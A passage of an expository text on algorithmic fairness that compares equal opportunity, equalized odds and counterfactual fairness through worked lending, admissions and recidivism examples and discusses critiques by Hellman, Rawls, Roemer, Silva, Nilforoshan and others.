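Suppose now that the lender's records give every applicant the correct label, and that 600 of the 1,000 people in group 0 repay, compared with 400 of the 1,000 in group 1. Suppose also that the difference comes from past injustice. For decades employers refused to hire people from group 1, so their families saved little, and people with little savings are more likely to default when they lose a job or fall ill. Without that history, 600 people in group 1 would have repaid too.

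### Why a perfect predictor always passes

A perfect predictor approves everyone who will repay and nobody who won't, so Ŷ = Y for every applicant. Its true positive rate in any group a is therefore

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = 1

By the same reasoning, the perfect predictor's false positive rate is zero in every group. The proof needs no assumption about why people repay or default. In the example, past exclusion turned 200 potential repayers in group 1 into defaulters. They have Y = 0, so the true positive rate excludes them, and the perfect predictor correctly classifies them as defaulters.

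This holds no matter how harsh the exclusion was. The table compares the perfect predictor with the imperfect lender that approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups.

| Repayers in group 1, out of 1,000 | Group 1 approval rate, perfect predictor | Group 1 approval rate, imperfect lender |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (no exclusion) | 60% | 52% |
| 400 | 40% | 38% |
| 200 | 20% | 24% |

Group 0's approval rates stay at 60% and 52% throughout. Both predictors satisfy equal opportunity in every row, and equalized odds as well.

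An audit leaves the 200 potential repayers out of the true positive rate, just as it leaves out the people whom the debt collector wrongly recorded as defaulters. The mislabelled people would repay a loan, but these 200 will default, so correcting the records can't help them.

### What disappears when auditors hold the outcome fixed

A group's approval rate depends on the lender's two error rates and on how many people in the group repay:

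approval rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × share who repay

The imperfect lender's approval rate for each group is 10% + 70% × the share who repay. The two approval rates, 52% and 38%, differ by 14 points, which is 70% of the 20-point difference in repayment. An auditor who compares error rates checks that the 10% and the 70% are the same in both groups, but doesn't compare the share who repay, which is the only part of the formula that past exclusion changed.

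The same thing happens in any comparison among people who are alike in something that an injustice has already affected. If a researcher studying whether smoking shortens lives compares only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs, the comparison leaves out the harm smoking does by damaging lungs, which is much of the total. In the lender's case, exclusion lowered savings and low savings caused defaults, so comparing only people who repaid leaves out the effect of exclusion on people's chances of repaying.

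Equal opportunity misses only the harm that makes people less likely to repay. If a loan officer also dislikes group 1 and turns away members who would repay, that group's true positive rate falls and the auditor will notice.

An auditor can also notice some inherited disadvantage when the predictor is imperfect. In Hardt and colleagues' wealth scenario, the most accurate score failed equal opportunity because one group was poorer, so the lender had to adjust the scores in that group's favour. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that past injustice can justify a more lenient policy of this kind, because people already harmed by that injustice have reason to reject a predictor that reproduces an unfair status quo.

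However, the adjustment compensates only for the lender's mistakes about people who would repay. As the score improves, the lender makes fewer of those mistakes and adjusts less. With a perfect score, it adjusts nothing, even though the wealth gap is as large as before.

### A simulated admissions committee

Covariate-based equal opportunity, which requires the same decision for people with the same covariates, similarly does not account for inherited disadvantage. Wang and colleagues simulated a university that admits students based on a test score out of 100. They gave men two extra points to represent easier access to test preparation. They also made the admissions committee prefer men to women with the same score.

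A standard model trained on 5,000 of the committee's decisions learned this preference. For two applicants who both scored 85, it gave the woman a 0.67 probability of admission and the man 0.84. Wang and colleagues corrected the model by averaging, at each score, the probability for a woman and the probability for a man, weighted by their shares of the population. Both applicants then had a probability of 0.77. (The plain average of the two published figures is nearer 0.76.)

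The correction removes the committee's prejudice but not the effect of unequal access to test preparation. A woman who would have scored 85 with a man's access to preparation scores 83, and the corrected model treats her like a man who scored 83.

In this simulation that has little effect on her, because Wang and colleagues set the disadvantage at only two points. When they adjusted for it as well, the woman who scored 85 rose to 0.78 and the man fell to 0.76. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, imagine a larger disadvantage, in which a girl who scored 85 would have scored 95 if her family had given her the same educational resources as her brothers. They note that the covariate-based criterion does not account for this unfairness.

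In real data, most of the disparity can remain after correction. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, with sex and race as the protected attributes. They estimated how its predictions would differ if the same people belonged to the advantaged or the disadvantaged group. The difference was 2.5 percentage points with the other covariates held fixed, and 16.2 points when they could change along with group membership. Their correction cut the first difference to zero but the second only to 14.1 points, 87% of its original size.

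The 14.1-point estimate depends on a causal diagram. Wang and colleagues assumed that sex and race influence people's other covariates and that no unmeasured cause distorts the comparison. They also didn't establish how much of that influence is unjust. Someone who thinks men and women freely choose different working hours, for example, would not want to correct for all of it.

### Swapping the names on a résumé

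Researchers often test for hiring discrimination by sending employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with distinctively white-sounding names received substantially more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because nothing else differed, the names must have caused the gap. Few other methods give such clear evidence of how an employer treats applicants.

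*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of audit for software that ranks job candidates. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write résumés for 100 fictional candidates for five jobs, in ten versions. One version was neutral, and the other nine added a signal about sex, age, place of residence, language or disability without changing the candidate's qualifications. A separate model then ranked the résumés by their similarity to the job description.

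Some of the fictional candidates suited the job and others didn't, so the researchers could also calculate true and false positive rates. The gaps in these rates between versions and the changes in candidates' scores were within the audit's limits for every signal. Some results for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for the ranking's quality were borderline, but one of these concerned the neutral version, so a demographic signal can't explain it.

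Yashwant and colleagues say that their design corresponds almost directly to counterfactual fairness. But counterfactual fairness also takes into account how an applicant's qualifications would have differed had they belonged to another group. Their audit keeps qualifications fixed, so it tests covariate-based equal opportunity instead. Its true positive rates also can't reflect a group's lower chance of becoming qualified, because every version of a candidate is equally qualified.

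*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) describes an investment bank that gives its female staff fewer responsibilities, smaller portfolios and slower promotions. When a senior job comes up, the bank compares candidates strictly on their records, and the men usually win. An auditor who swaps the names on the applications will find that the bank's decisions stay the same, because its earlier discrimination is now in the records. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

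A name swap can even miss prejudice in the ranking itself. Yashwant and colleagues mention an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalize résumés containing the word "women's". If an auditor changes only the name on such a résumé, both versions will receive the same penalty.

### The defence of accurate judgement

Some people don't consider any of this a fault in equal opportunity. Arguing against demographic parity, Hardt and colleagues wrote that the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". On this view, the lender's job is to judge correctly who will repay. If it does so for everyone, nobody can complain that it treated them worse because of their group.

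Philosophers call a similar idea formal equality of opportunity. It requires a competition to be open to everyone and decided only on relevant qualifications. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, explain its limits with an example from Bernard Williams. A society lets any child compete to become a warrior, but only the children of warriors get the training needed to win. The competition is formally fair, even though the other children have no realistic chance.

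Arif Khan and colleagues place Hardt and colleagues' criterion one step beyond this, under what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity. Suppose a college entrance test underestimates students who can't afford to prepare for it. Formal-plus requires the college to correct for the test's errors, for example by giving those students extra points, so that the college predicts their performance accurately. But Fishkin points out that Williams's example doesn't depend on a bad test. The children of warriors really are the most likely to become the best warriors, so a college or army that cares only about accurate prediction has nothing to correct.

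The defence is strongest when a wrong prediction would hurt the applicant. Lending to the 200 people who would default because of past exclusion would leave them with debts they can't repay. The lender can also reply that it did not exclude anybody from work, and that a government can do far more about the consequences than a bank.

But a predictor that matches the actual outcome shows only that the lender made no mistake about any applicant, not that it is fair to base loans on that outcome. The lender may also have helped to cause the outcome. Arif Khan and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a borrower with bad credit who gets a loan at an extortionate interest rate, defaults because of the rate, and has worse credit the next time they apply. A later prediction that this borrower will default may be perfectly accurate.

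### Compounding an earlier injustice

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice. A decision maker compounds an injustice by using the harm it caused someone as a reason to disadvantage them further. In the running example, employers wronged people in group 1 by refusing to hire them, which left them without savings. The lender compounds that injustice when it refuses them a loan because they lack savings.

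Hellman's objection answers the lender's reply that it excluded nobody, because the objection concerns what the lender does now, regardless of who committed the original wrong. The lender can do this without prejudice or error. An equal opportunity audit would not reveal it, because the audit doesn't examine why people have low savings.

The argument applies less clearly to lending than to jobs or college places. If a loan would harm someone who is going to default, refusing it arguably does not make them worse off. Someone who is refused a job they could have learned to do has a stronger complaint.

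It is also difficult to act on. The lender may know that exclusion created 200 of the 600 defaulters in group 1 without knowing which 200. If it lowers the cut-off for the whole group, some of the benefit will go to people whose families escaped the exclusion, while applicants in group 0 whose poverty has an equally unjust cause will get none.

Hellman also treats the duty as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. That seems right, since a hospital should not hire an unqualified surgeon even if an unjust school system explains the lack of qualifications. The duty therefore can't replace equal opportunity as a test that a predictor passes or fails, but it shows that an accurate decision maker may still need to justify a decision.

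### Fair chances over a lifetime

Other critics argue for substantive equality of opportunity, which concerns people's chances over their whole lives and not only how a lender or employer judges them on one day. In John Rawls's version, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social position they start from. The situation of the 200 people in group 1 clearly violates this principle, since they would have repaid if their families had started with the same chances.

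Rawls, however, was writing about the institutions of a whole society. Arif Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that it is unclear how to apply the principle to a single decision. They suggest that a college should estimate applicants' native talent, allowing for their circumstances, and then give those from disadvantaged backgrounds extra help, such as tutoring and scholarships, so that they can succeed after admission despite poor schooling.

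The economist John Roemer proposed a rule that is easier to apply. It divides people into types according to circumstances they did not choose, such as their parents' income, and compares each person only with others of the same type. On Roemer's account, two people at the same percentile of their respective types have made the same effort and deserve the same result. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a score of 85 is higher than the scores of 85% of women and 83% of men, so Roemer's rule would give a woman with that score the same result as a man who scored 87.

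Roemer's rule selects everyone above a given percentile of their own type, so it accepts the same share of each type. If the types are the protected groups, this is demographic parity, and the rule faces the objections that Hardt and colleagues raised to it. The rule also assumes that differences between types are entirely due to circumstances. That is plausible for access to test preparation but much less so for every difference between, say, two religious groups.

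Researchers have disagreed about where equalized odds belongs among these ideas. In 2019 Hoda Heidari and colleagues connected it with Rawls's principle, using economists' models of equal opportunity. In 2021 Arif Khan and colleagues also listed it among the criteria that researchers use to put Rawls's view into practice, but a year later they rejected the connection. The later position is more convincing. Equalized odds treats people as equals if they have the same outcome, so it expresses Rawls's principle only if outcomes reflect nothing but talent and motivation, which rules out inherited disadvantage.

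Arif Khan and colleagues also use life chances to interpret the dispute over COMPAS. Equal error rates and calibration conflict because outcomes differ between groups. They regard such differences as a rough sign that the groups have not had the same chances in life. In the running example, the conflict would disappear if 600 people in each group repaid, since approved applicants would then repay equally often in both groups. This interpretation fits lending and rearrest better than heart failure, which can differ between men and women for biological reasons.

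### Choosing what the data should measure

One way to locate the disagreement is to compare each side's assumptions about the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities a decision maker would ideally use, such as an applicant's knowledge of a job. The observed space contains what the decision maker can measure, such as years of experience, and the decision space contains the decisions.

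They call a rule fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Formally, if two people are at most ε apart in the construct space, their decisions must be at most ε′ apart. Since nobody can observe the construct space, the decision maker has to make an assumption about it:

- **What you see is what you get.** The measurements match the qualities, apart from small errors. Friedler and colleagues express this as a limit on distortion, which is the largest amount by which measuring people changes the distance between any two of them. If two applicants differ by 10 points in ability but by 25 on the test, the distortion is at least 15.
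- **We're all equal.** The groups are similar in the construct space, so any large difference between them in the data comes from how someone measured it.

Friedler and colleagues argue that a decision maker can guarantee fairness to individuals only under the first assumption, and that methods for preventing discrimination between groups need the second. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies the distinction to arrests. Since researchers usually can't measure reoffending directly, they have to assume either that rearrest rates reflect it accurately or that the groups reoffend equally often.

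The rule that similar people should receive similar decisions compares individuals instead of groups, but according to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), anyone applying it still has to decide whether to accept people's recorded features at face value. For example, two applicants from different groups who both score 85 on a test are similar only if the test was equally hard for both groups.

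Neither assumption quite describes the example in this section. Every record is right, so what you see is what you get, but the groups are not equal, since fewer people in group 1 will repay. Friedler and colleagues define the construct space as people's true qualities "at the time chosen for the decision". Exclusion has already affected those qualities by then, so critics still object to the result.

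A college could choose an earlier time, a possibility Friedler and colleagues raise when they ask at what point in a person's life an admissions office should measure intelligence or potential. If the college wants to know what applicants can do today, an 85 on a good test is accurate. If it wants to know what they could have done with equal schooling, the same 85 underestimates a student from a poor school. The college has to decide which of these it should care about, because data cannot settle that question.

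Weerts and colleagues make the choice explicit with a framework that includes a separate "potential space", which represents people's innate potential to develop the relevant qualities. They use the term "life's bias" for the circumstances that stop people from realizing that potential. Measurement bias arises later, when records misrepresent people's actual qualities. If the groups have equal potential and only unjust circumstances separate them, there is a case for demographic parity.

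That case depends on the decision being good for whoever receives it, as a job interview usually is. Weerts and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hospital predicts who will develop a deadly disease so that it can offer preventive treatment with severe side effects. Two groups have the same innate risk, but one has less access to nutritious food and gets the disease more often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in that group will become ill, compared with 100 of 1,000 in the other, and the hospital can predict exactly who they are. Under demographic parity, it might treat 150 people in each group. Then 50 people in the disadvantaged group who will become ill go untreated, while 50 healthy people in the other group suffer side effects without any benefit.

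Equal opportunity gives the right answer here, because the hospital can satisfy it by treating both the 200 and the 100. Unlike in lending, the outcome here measures need. Injustice made more people in the disadvantaged group ill, so an accurate predictor gives that group more treatment. When the outcome measures merit or ability to pay, injustice lowers the disadvantaged group's outcomes, so an accurate predictor gives that group less.

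### Bias-preserving criteria and European law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call fairness criteria "bias-preserving" if they take existing inequalities as their starting point. Equal opportunity is bias-preserving because a predictor can satisfy it by reproducing every inequality in the recorded outcomes. They contrast these criteria with "bias-transforming" ones, which, the Oxford Internet Institute explains, require decision makers to choose explicitly which biases a system should exhibit, and hence which ones they can justify.

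The distinction matters in the European Union because EU law prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A minimum height for a job, for example, disadvantages women. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law aims at substantive equality. They quote a 1965 speech in which US President Lyndon Johnson said it is not fair to take someone who has spent years in chains, free them, bring them to the starting line of a race and tell them to compete.

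Wachter and colleagues claim that using a bias-preserving criterion to make decisions, where people know of an unjustified inequality, can create an initial case of discrimination, though they do not think the law forbids such criteria. The decision maker then has to prove either that no discrimination occurred or that the practice was a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For instance, a fire service can justify physical requirements on safety grounds even if fewer women meet them. They advise organizations that use these criteria to prepare such a justification in advance.

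They also list situations in which a bias-preserving criterion is enough, such as when the true outcome is known exactly, as with a biopsy result, or when a court or legislature has already accepted the disparity. The list also includes systems that researchers build to diagnose inequality in society, which have to reproduce the inequality to measure it.

"Bias-preserving" fairly describes what equal opportunity allows, but the term can mislead readers about how the criterion affects an imperfect predictor. In the wealth scenario, satisfying equalized odds, which is also classed as bias-preserving, made the gap in approval rates much smaller than the gap in repayment.

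The classification also does not settle which criterion is better in a particular case. In the disease example, the hospital following the bias-preserving criterion treats everyone who needs treatment, unlike the one that insists on equal treatment rates. For a bank or an employer, the legal question is whether it can justify relying on an outcome that past injustice helped produce. A bank's low default rate among approved borrowers would be relevant evidence, but equal true positive rates would not, because the rates would be equal whether the injustice was large, small or absent.

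## Causal criteria that ask what would have happened to the same person

A perfect predictor refuses loans to the 200 people in group 1 who would have repaid if employers had not excluded their families from work. It still satisfies equal opportunity, which compares only people who repay. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva defined a predictor as counterfactually fair if it would have made the same prediction about someone if they had belonged to another group, with everything that follows from group membership changed too.

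### How to compute a counterfactual

Formally, for anyone with covariates x in group a, the criterion requires that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a), for every prediction y and every other group a′.

U stands for a person's background factors, unrecorded causes that group membership does not affect. The subscript A←a′ means "with group membership set to a′". Both sides of the formula condition on the same record, so they describe the same person in two situations. The formula compares probabilities because the record may not determine the background factors exactly.

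To compute the right-hand side, a modeller needs a causal diagram and an equation for each variable that group membership affects. Suppose the lender assumes that an applicant's savings, in thousands of dollars, are

X = 10 − 4A + U

so that past exclusion costs everyone in group 1 $4,000, and U covers everything else, such as thrift or luck. A woman from group 1 has $7,000. The computation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

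1. Infer her background factors from her record. Since 7 = 10 − 4 + U, U is 1.
2. Change her group from 1 to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute what follows. Her savings become 10 + 1, or $11,000, and the modeller runs the predictor on the new record.

If the lender approves everyone with at least $9,000, it refuses her but would have approved her if she had been in group 0, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

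### Which predictors pass

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not cause, directly or through other variables. Changing a person's group does not change those variables, so the prediction stays the same. The lender could, for example, approve everyone whose U is at least −1. Since U equals X − 10 + 4A, the lender has to use group membership to remove its effect, and the cut-off is $9,000 in group 0 and $5,000 in group 1.

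Leaving group membership out can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the car's colour will overcharge them. In a linear version, the preference for red is X = αA + βU and accident risk is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness. If the insurer predicts Y from both X and A, ordinary regression gives

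(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

and race cancels out. This works only because race has no effect on accidents. When group membership affects the outcome itself, ordinary regression retains that effect and the prediction is unfair.

Kusner and colleagues therefore give a more general algorithm. For each person in the training data, the modeller draws many plausible values of U given that person's record, then trains a predictor of Y on those values and on any covariates that group membership does not affect. For a new applicant, the modeller averages the predictions over plausible values of U for that applicant.

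A perfect predictor of repayment can fail the criterion. If the 200 people had belonged to group 0, they would have repaid and the predictor would have approved them, so its decision depends on their group. Kusner and colleagues intend this result. They regard the effect of group membership on default as a punishment for something outside people's control, and want the lender to use Y only to learn how background factors relate to repayment.

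However, the 200 people will still default. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, accepts that a loan may not help such applicants. He suggests that a lender could screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction and rank the rest by the fair one, while governments or charities share the cost of failures. This is sensible, but it means that a lender can't rely on counterfactually fair predictions alone.

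### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted students' first-year grades from their race, sex, undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both sets of grades and LSAT scores, so no recorded covariate was safe to use directly. Instead, they inferred background factors in two ways.

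Their "Fair K" model assumes that race, sex and an unrecorded variable, the student's knowledge, all affect the exam score and both sets of grades. It predicts first-year grades from inferred knowledge. "Fair Add" makes the stronger assumption that each score is the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and a personal remainder. Kusner and colleagues estimated each remainder by subtracting the score predicted from race and sex alone, then used the remainders to predict first-year grades.

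The table gives each model's root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of its mistakes and gives more weight to large ones.

| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Undergraduate grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Undergraduate grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Personal remainders | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the full model's. Some of this difference may not be a real loss of accuracy, because Kusner and colleagues measured errors against first-year grades, which they considered biased.

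They also generated records for the same students with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, which had little estimated effect on the scores. The unaware model's predictions also changed with race, though less, so deleting race from the inputs did not fully remove its effect.

That test assumed that the causal model behind Fair K was true, which guaranteed that Fair K would pass. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally evaluate causal methods under the methods' own assumptions. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy the method loses, but it can't show that real students would have received the same predictions if they had been of another race.

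### Accepting some routes and rejecting others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every causal route from group membership to the prediction, including routes that many people consider legitimate. Path-specific criteria let the modeller declare some of these routes acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues developed one such criterion in 2017 and discussed the Berkeley admissions case. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser published another in 2018.

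*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that sees only applicants' race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the test score both through preparation for college and by other means, such as coaching for the test. The college might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but reject the effect that passes through the other means.

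The modeller applies such a criterion by changing race only along the rejected route. Suppose opportunities are 10 in group 0 and 8 in group 1, preparation is five times opportunities, and the test score is preparation plus three times opportunities. An applicant from group 1 has preparation of 40 and a score of 40 + 24, or 64. Changing race along every route would raise preparation to 50 and the score to 80. Changing it only along the rejected route would leave preparation at 40 and raise the score to 40 + 30, or 70. The college should therefore add 16 points to the applicant's score under counterfactual fairness and 6 under the path-specific criterion.

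Deciding which routes are fair is a moral judgement. A lender who thinks differences in savings reflect personal choice will accept the route through savings, while one who blames them on past exclusion will reject it. The two can agree on the data and the causal diagram and still disagree about who should get a loan.

### Splitting an error-rate gap by its causes

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, still compare error rates but also ask what causes the gap. One reason they give is that a plaintiff in a US discrimination case must show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, which unequal error rates alone don't establish.

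In their example, three classifiers predict reoffending. One uses only the defendant's race, another only prior convictions, and the third only other demographic information, such as age. In the data, all the Black defendants are young and have prior convictions, while all the white defendants are older and have none, so the three classifiers make identical predictions. Each wrongly flags every Black defendant who does not reoffend and no white defendants, so the false positive rates for the two groups differ by 100 percentage points. But the first classifier discriminates directly by race, the second through convictions that race has influenced, and the third through age, which is correlated with race but not caused by it.

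To tell such cases apart, Zhang and Bareinboim divide the gap into three parts. Each part concerns defendants who do not reoffend:

- The direct part is how a white defendant's prediction would change if the classifier took the defendant to be Black, with convictions and age unchanged.
- The indirect part is how it would change if the defendant had the convictions they would have had as a Black person who did not reoffend.
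- The spurious part is the difference that would remain between white and Black defendants if the causal effects of race were the same for everyone, for example because one group is younger.

They prove that, for any classifier and any causal model,

gap(0→1) = direct(0→1) − indirect(1→0) − spurious(1→0)

where 0→1 means a change from group 0 to group 1. The last two terms have minus signs because they measure the opposite change.

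In a simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one classifier with no fairness constraint, a second with its gap limited to half the original, and a third with each of the gap's three parts limited to half. A positive number in the table means more wrongful flags for group 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Direct part, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −48 | +38 |
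| Gap halved | 90.4% | −24 | +62 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −24 | +19 |

In the unconstrained classifier, direct discrimination against group 1 was large, but the other two parts outweighed it. Halving the gap increased direct discrimination by 24 points, which accounts for the entire reduction. An auditor who measured only error rates would have concluded that the classifier had become fairer.

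Zhang and Bareinboim also trained classifiers on the COMPAS data. The unconstrained classifier was 74.6% accurate and had a gap of 7.7 points. The one trained with the gap limited to 1 point was 73.7% accurate and had a gap of 0.5 points. They could not estimate the direct part for either classifier because prior convictions are related to reoffending, so comparing only people who did not reoffend mixes effects that the method must separate.

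Zhang and Bareinboim therefore removed prior convictions from the inputs. The direct part was 6.6 points for an unconstrained classifier and 1.5 points for one with a limited error-rate gap. A classifier trained to limit the direct part itself reduced it to 0.1 points, with 72.1% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because 1.5 points is not far above the 1-point limit and they had to discard a useful covariate to measure the direct part.

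All three parts compare people with the same recorded outcome, so the method can't detect the debt collector's false defaults or the exclusion that turned 200 potential repayers into defaulters.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal model adds little to demographic parity. Background factors do not depend on group membership, so they have the same distribution in every group. A predictor that uses only those factors therefore accepts the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Conversely, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background factor. A second predictor that repeats this factor is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group does not change the factor.

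They also reran the law-school experiment with a much simpler method, which finds a student's percentile within their own group and assigns the grade at the same percentile of the whole population. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of Fair K. Their version of Fair Add had a lower error, 0.908, but clearly failed a statistical test of demographic parity.

Silva accepts the first direction only for the simplest causal diagrams. Suppose group 1 is younger on average, but group membership doesn't cause the difference. A predictor that uses age can then be counterfactually fair and still accept different shares of the two groups. He attributes results like Fair Add's to causal models that don't fit the real data.

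He rejects the reverse direction because calling a predictor's output a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. An example with two kinds of people, equally common in both groups, shows what can go wrong.

| | Savings in group 0 | Savings in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Second kind | $8,000 | $6,000 |

The lender approves the richer half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. The richer half is the first kind of applicant in group 0 and the second kind in group 1, so every applicant would have got the opposite decision in the other group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point about a university that satisfies demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced fewer barriers.

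The lender can't detect the problem from its records, which would be identical if the first kind had $6,000 in group 1 and the second kind $4,000. In that case the lender would be counterfactually fair. Silva gives a version with normally distributed scores, in which fairness depends on the correlation between the scores a person would have in the two groups. Nobody can observe that correlation, because each person's score is observed in only one group.

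Rosenblatt and Witter consider a setting where they can build any causal model they choose. That settles the dispute in Silva's favour, because a criterion that anyone can meet by inventing a suitable model provides no protection. But the first direction of their argument matters in practice, because under the simple diagrams that researchers often draw, a counterfactually fair predictor is open to the same objections as demographic parity. For example, a doctor predicting heart failure would have to ignore the biological effects of sex unless a path-specific criterion allowed them.

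Rosenblatt and Witter also think a fair method should preserve the order of people within each group. In the table, that would keep the person with $4,000 below the person with $6,000, even though the first has less only because exclusion cost them more.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) work out a more exact relationship between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity. They assume that a student's ability does not depend on group membership and can be determined from the records. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people with the same ability, which is stricter than parity overall. Their method ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability, then replaces it with the average, across groups, of the predictions at that rank.

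They compared this with a method that enforces only overall parity, using the law-school records of Black and white students. When they estimated ability with a model like Fair K's, the parity method left 8.8% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness and the new method left 0.9%, with almost the same accuracy. When they estimated ability with a neural network instead, the parity method raised counterfactual unfairness to 16.6 times the original model's level, while the new method cut it to 20% of that level. The new method did better both times, but the change in the parity method's result shows how much measured counterfactual unfairness depends on how researchers estimate ability.

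### Policies that every decision maker would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the consequences of causal criteria. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places, where group 1 had fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores. They considered decision makers who all want more graduates but differ in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from group 1.

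Counterfactual fairness and the path-specific criterion that rejects only the coaching route both forced the college to hold a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Every one of these decision makers would have preferred another available policy, because it would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from group 1.

The lottery follows from uncertainty about what an applicant would have scored in the other group. Suppose applicants from group 0 who score 95 have the highest chance of admission of anyone. If they had belonged to group 1, they might have had any score. The criterion requires their actual chance of admission to equal the average chance over those possible scores. Since no chance is higher than theirs, the average can match it only if every score in group 1 carries that same chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that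 everyone in group 0 must have that chance too.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness or a path-specific criterion are worse for all such decision makers than some alternative. They prove a similar result for equalized odds, so this is no reason to go back to that criterion.

The lottery result does not hold if belonging to group 1 lowers everyone's score by the same amount, because the college can then satisfy the criterion with a lower cut-off for group 1. Fair Add and the lender's savings equation both rely on this assumption. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect it to hold rarely, since race probably affects different people's scores differently.

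Silva replies that counterfactual fairness restricts which information a prediction may use and was never meant to allocate limited places. After making fair predictions, a college can still pursue other goals, such as admitting a minimum number of students from a particular background. He concedes that the 2017 paper's abstract used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably. This defends the definition, but it does not help a college that applies the criterion to its admissions decisions, a use that the abstract's wording encouraged.

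The phrase "every decision maker" also covers only people who care about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to penalize applicants for the effects of racism might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates to avoid doing so. Even so, a lottery would be hard to defend to students from group 1 if another policy would have admitted more of them.

### Whether anyone could have belonged to another race

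These criteria assume that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race or sex. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that it often doesn't. In their view, the social facts that a causal diagram treats as effects of race or sex are part of what those categories are. If so, a modeller cannot change someone's race first and then work out what follows. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart raised a related objection in 2021. As Rosenblatt and Witter summarize it, counterfactual fairness may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories, because some categories may not allow this kind of change.

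One reply is to change only how a decision maker perceives someone's race, as in the résumé experiments. Nilforoshan and colleagues say this can sometimes resolve the difficulty, but it leaves out inherited disadvantage, which was the main reason for wanting a causal criterion.

In a more ambitious reply, Kusner and colleagues treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. Silva adds that particular aspects of race can be causes even though race is complex.

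This reply works well for the lender, who can ask whether an applicant would have repaid if employers had hired her parents. That question doesn't require imagining her as a member of another race. But the answer depends on which changes the modeller includes. One modeller might change only the parents' jobs, while another might also change the neighbourhood and the school, and they could reach different verdicts on the same predictor. Anyone who claims that a predictor is counterfactually fair should therefore say which changes they considered.

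### Working without a trusted diagram

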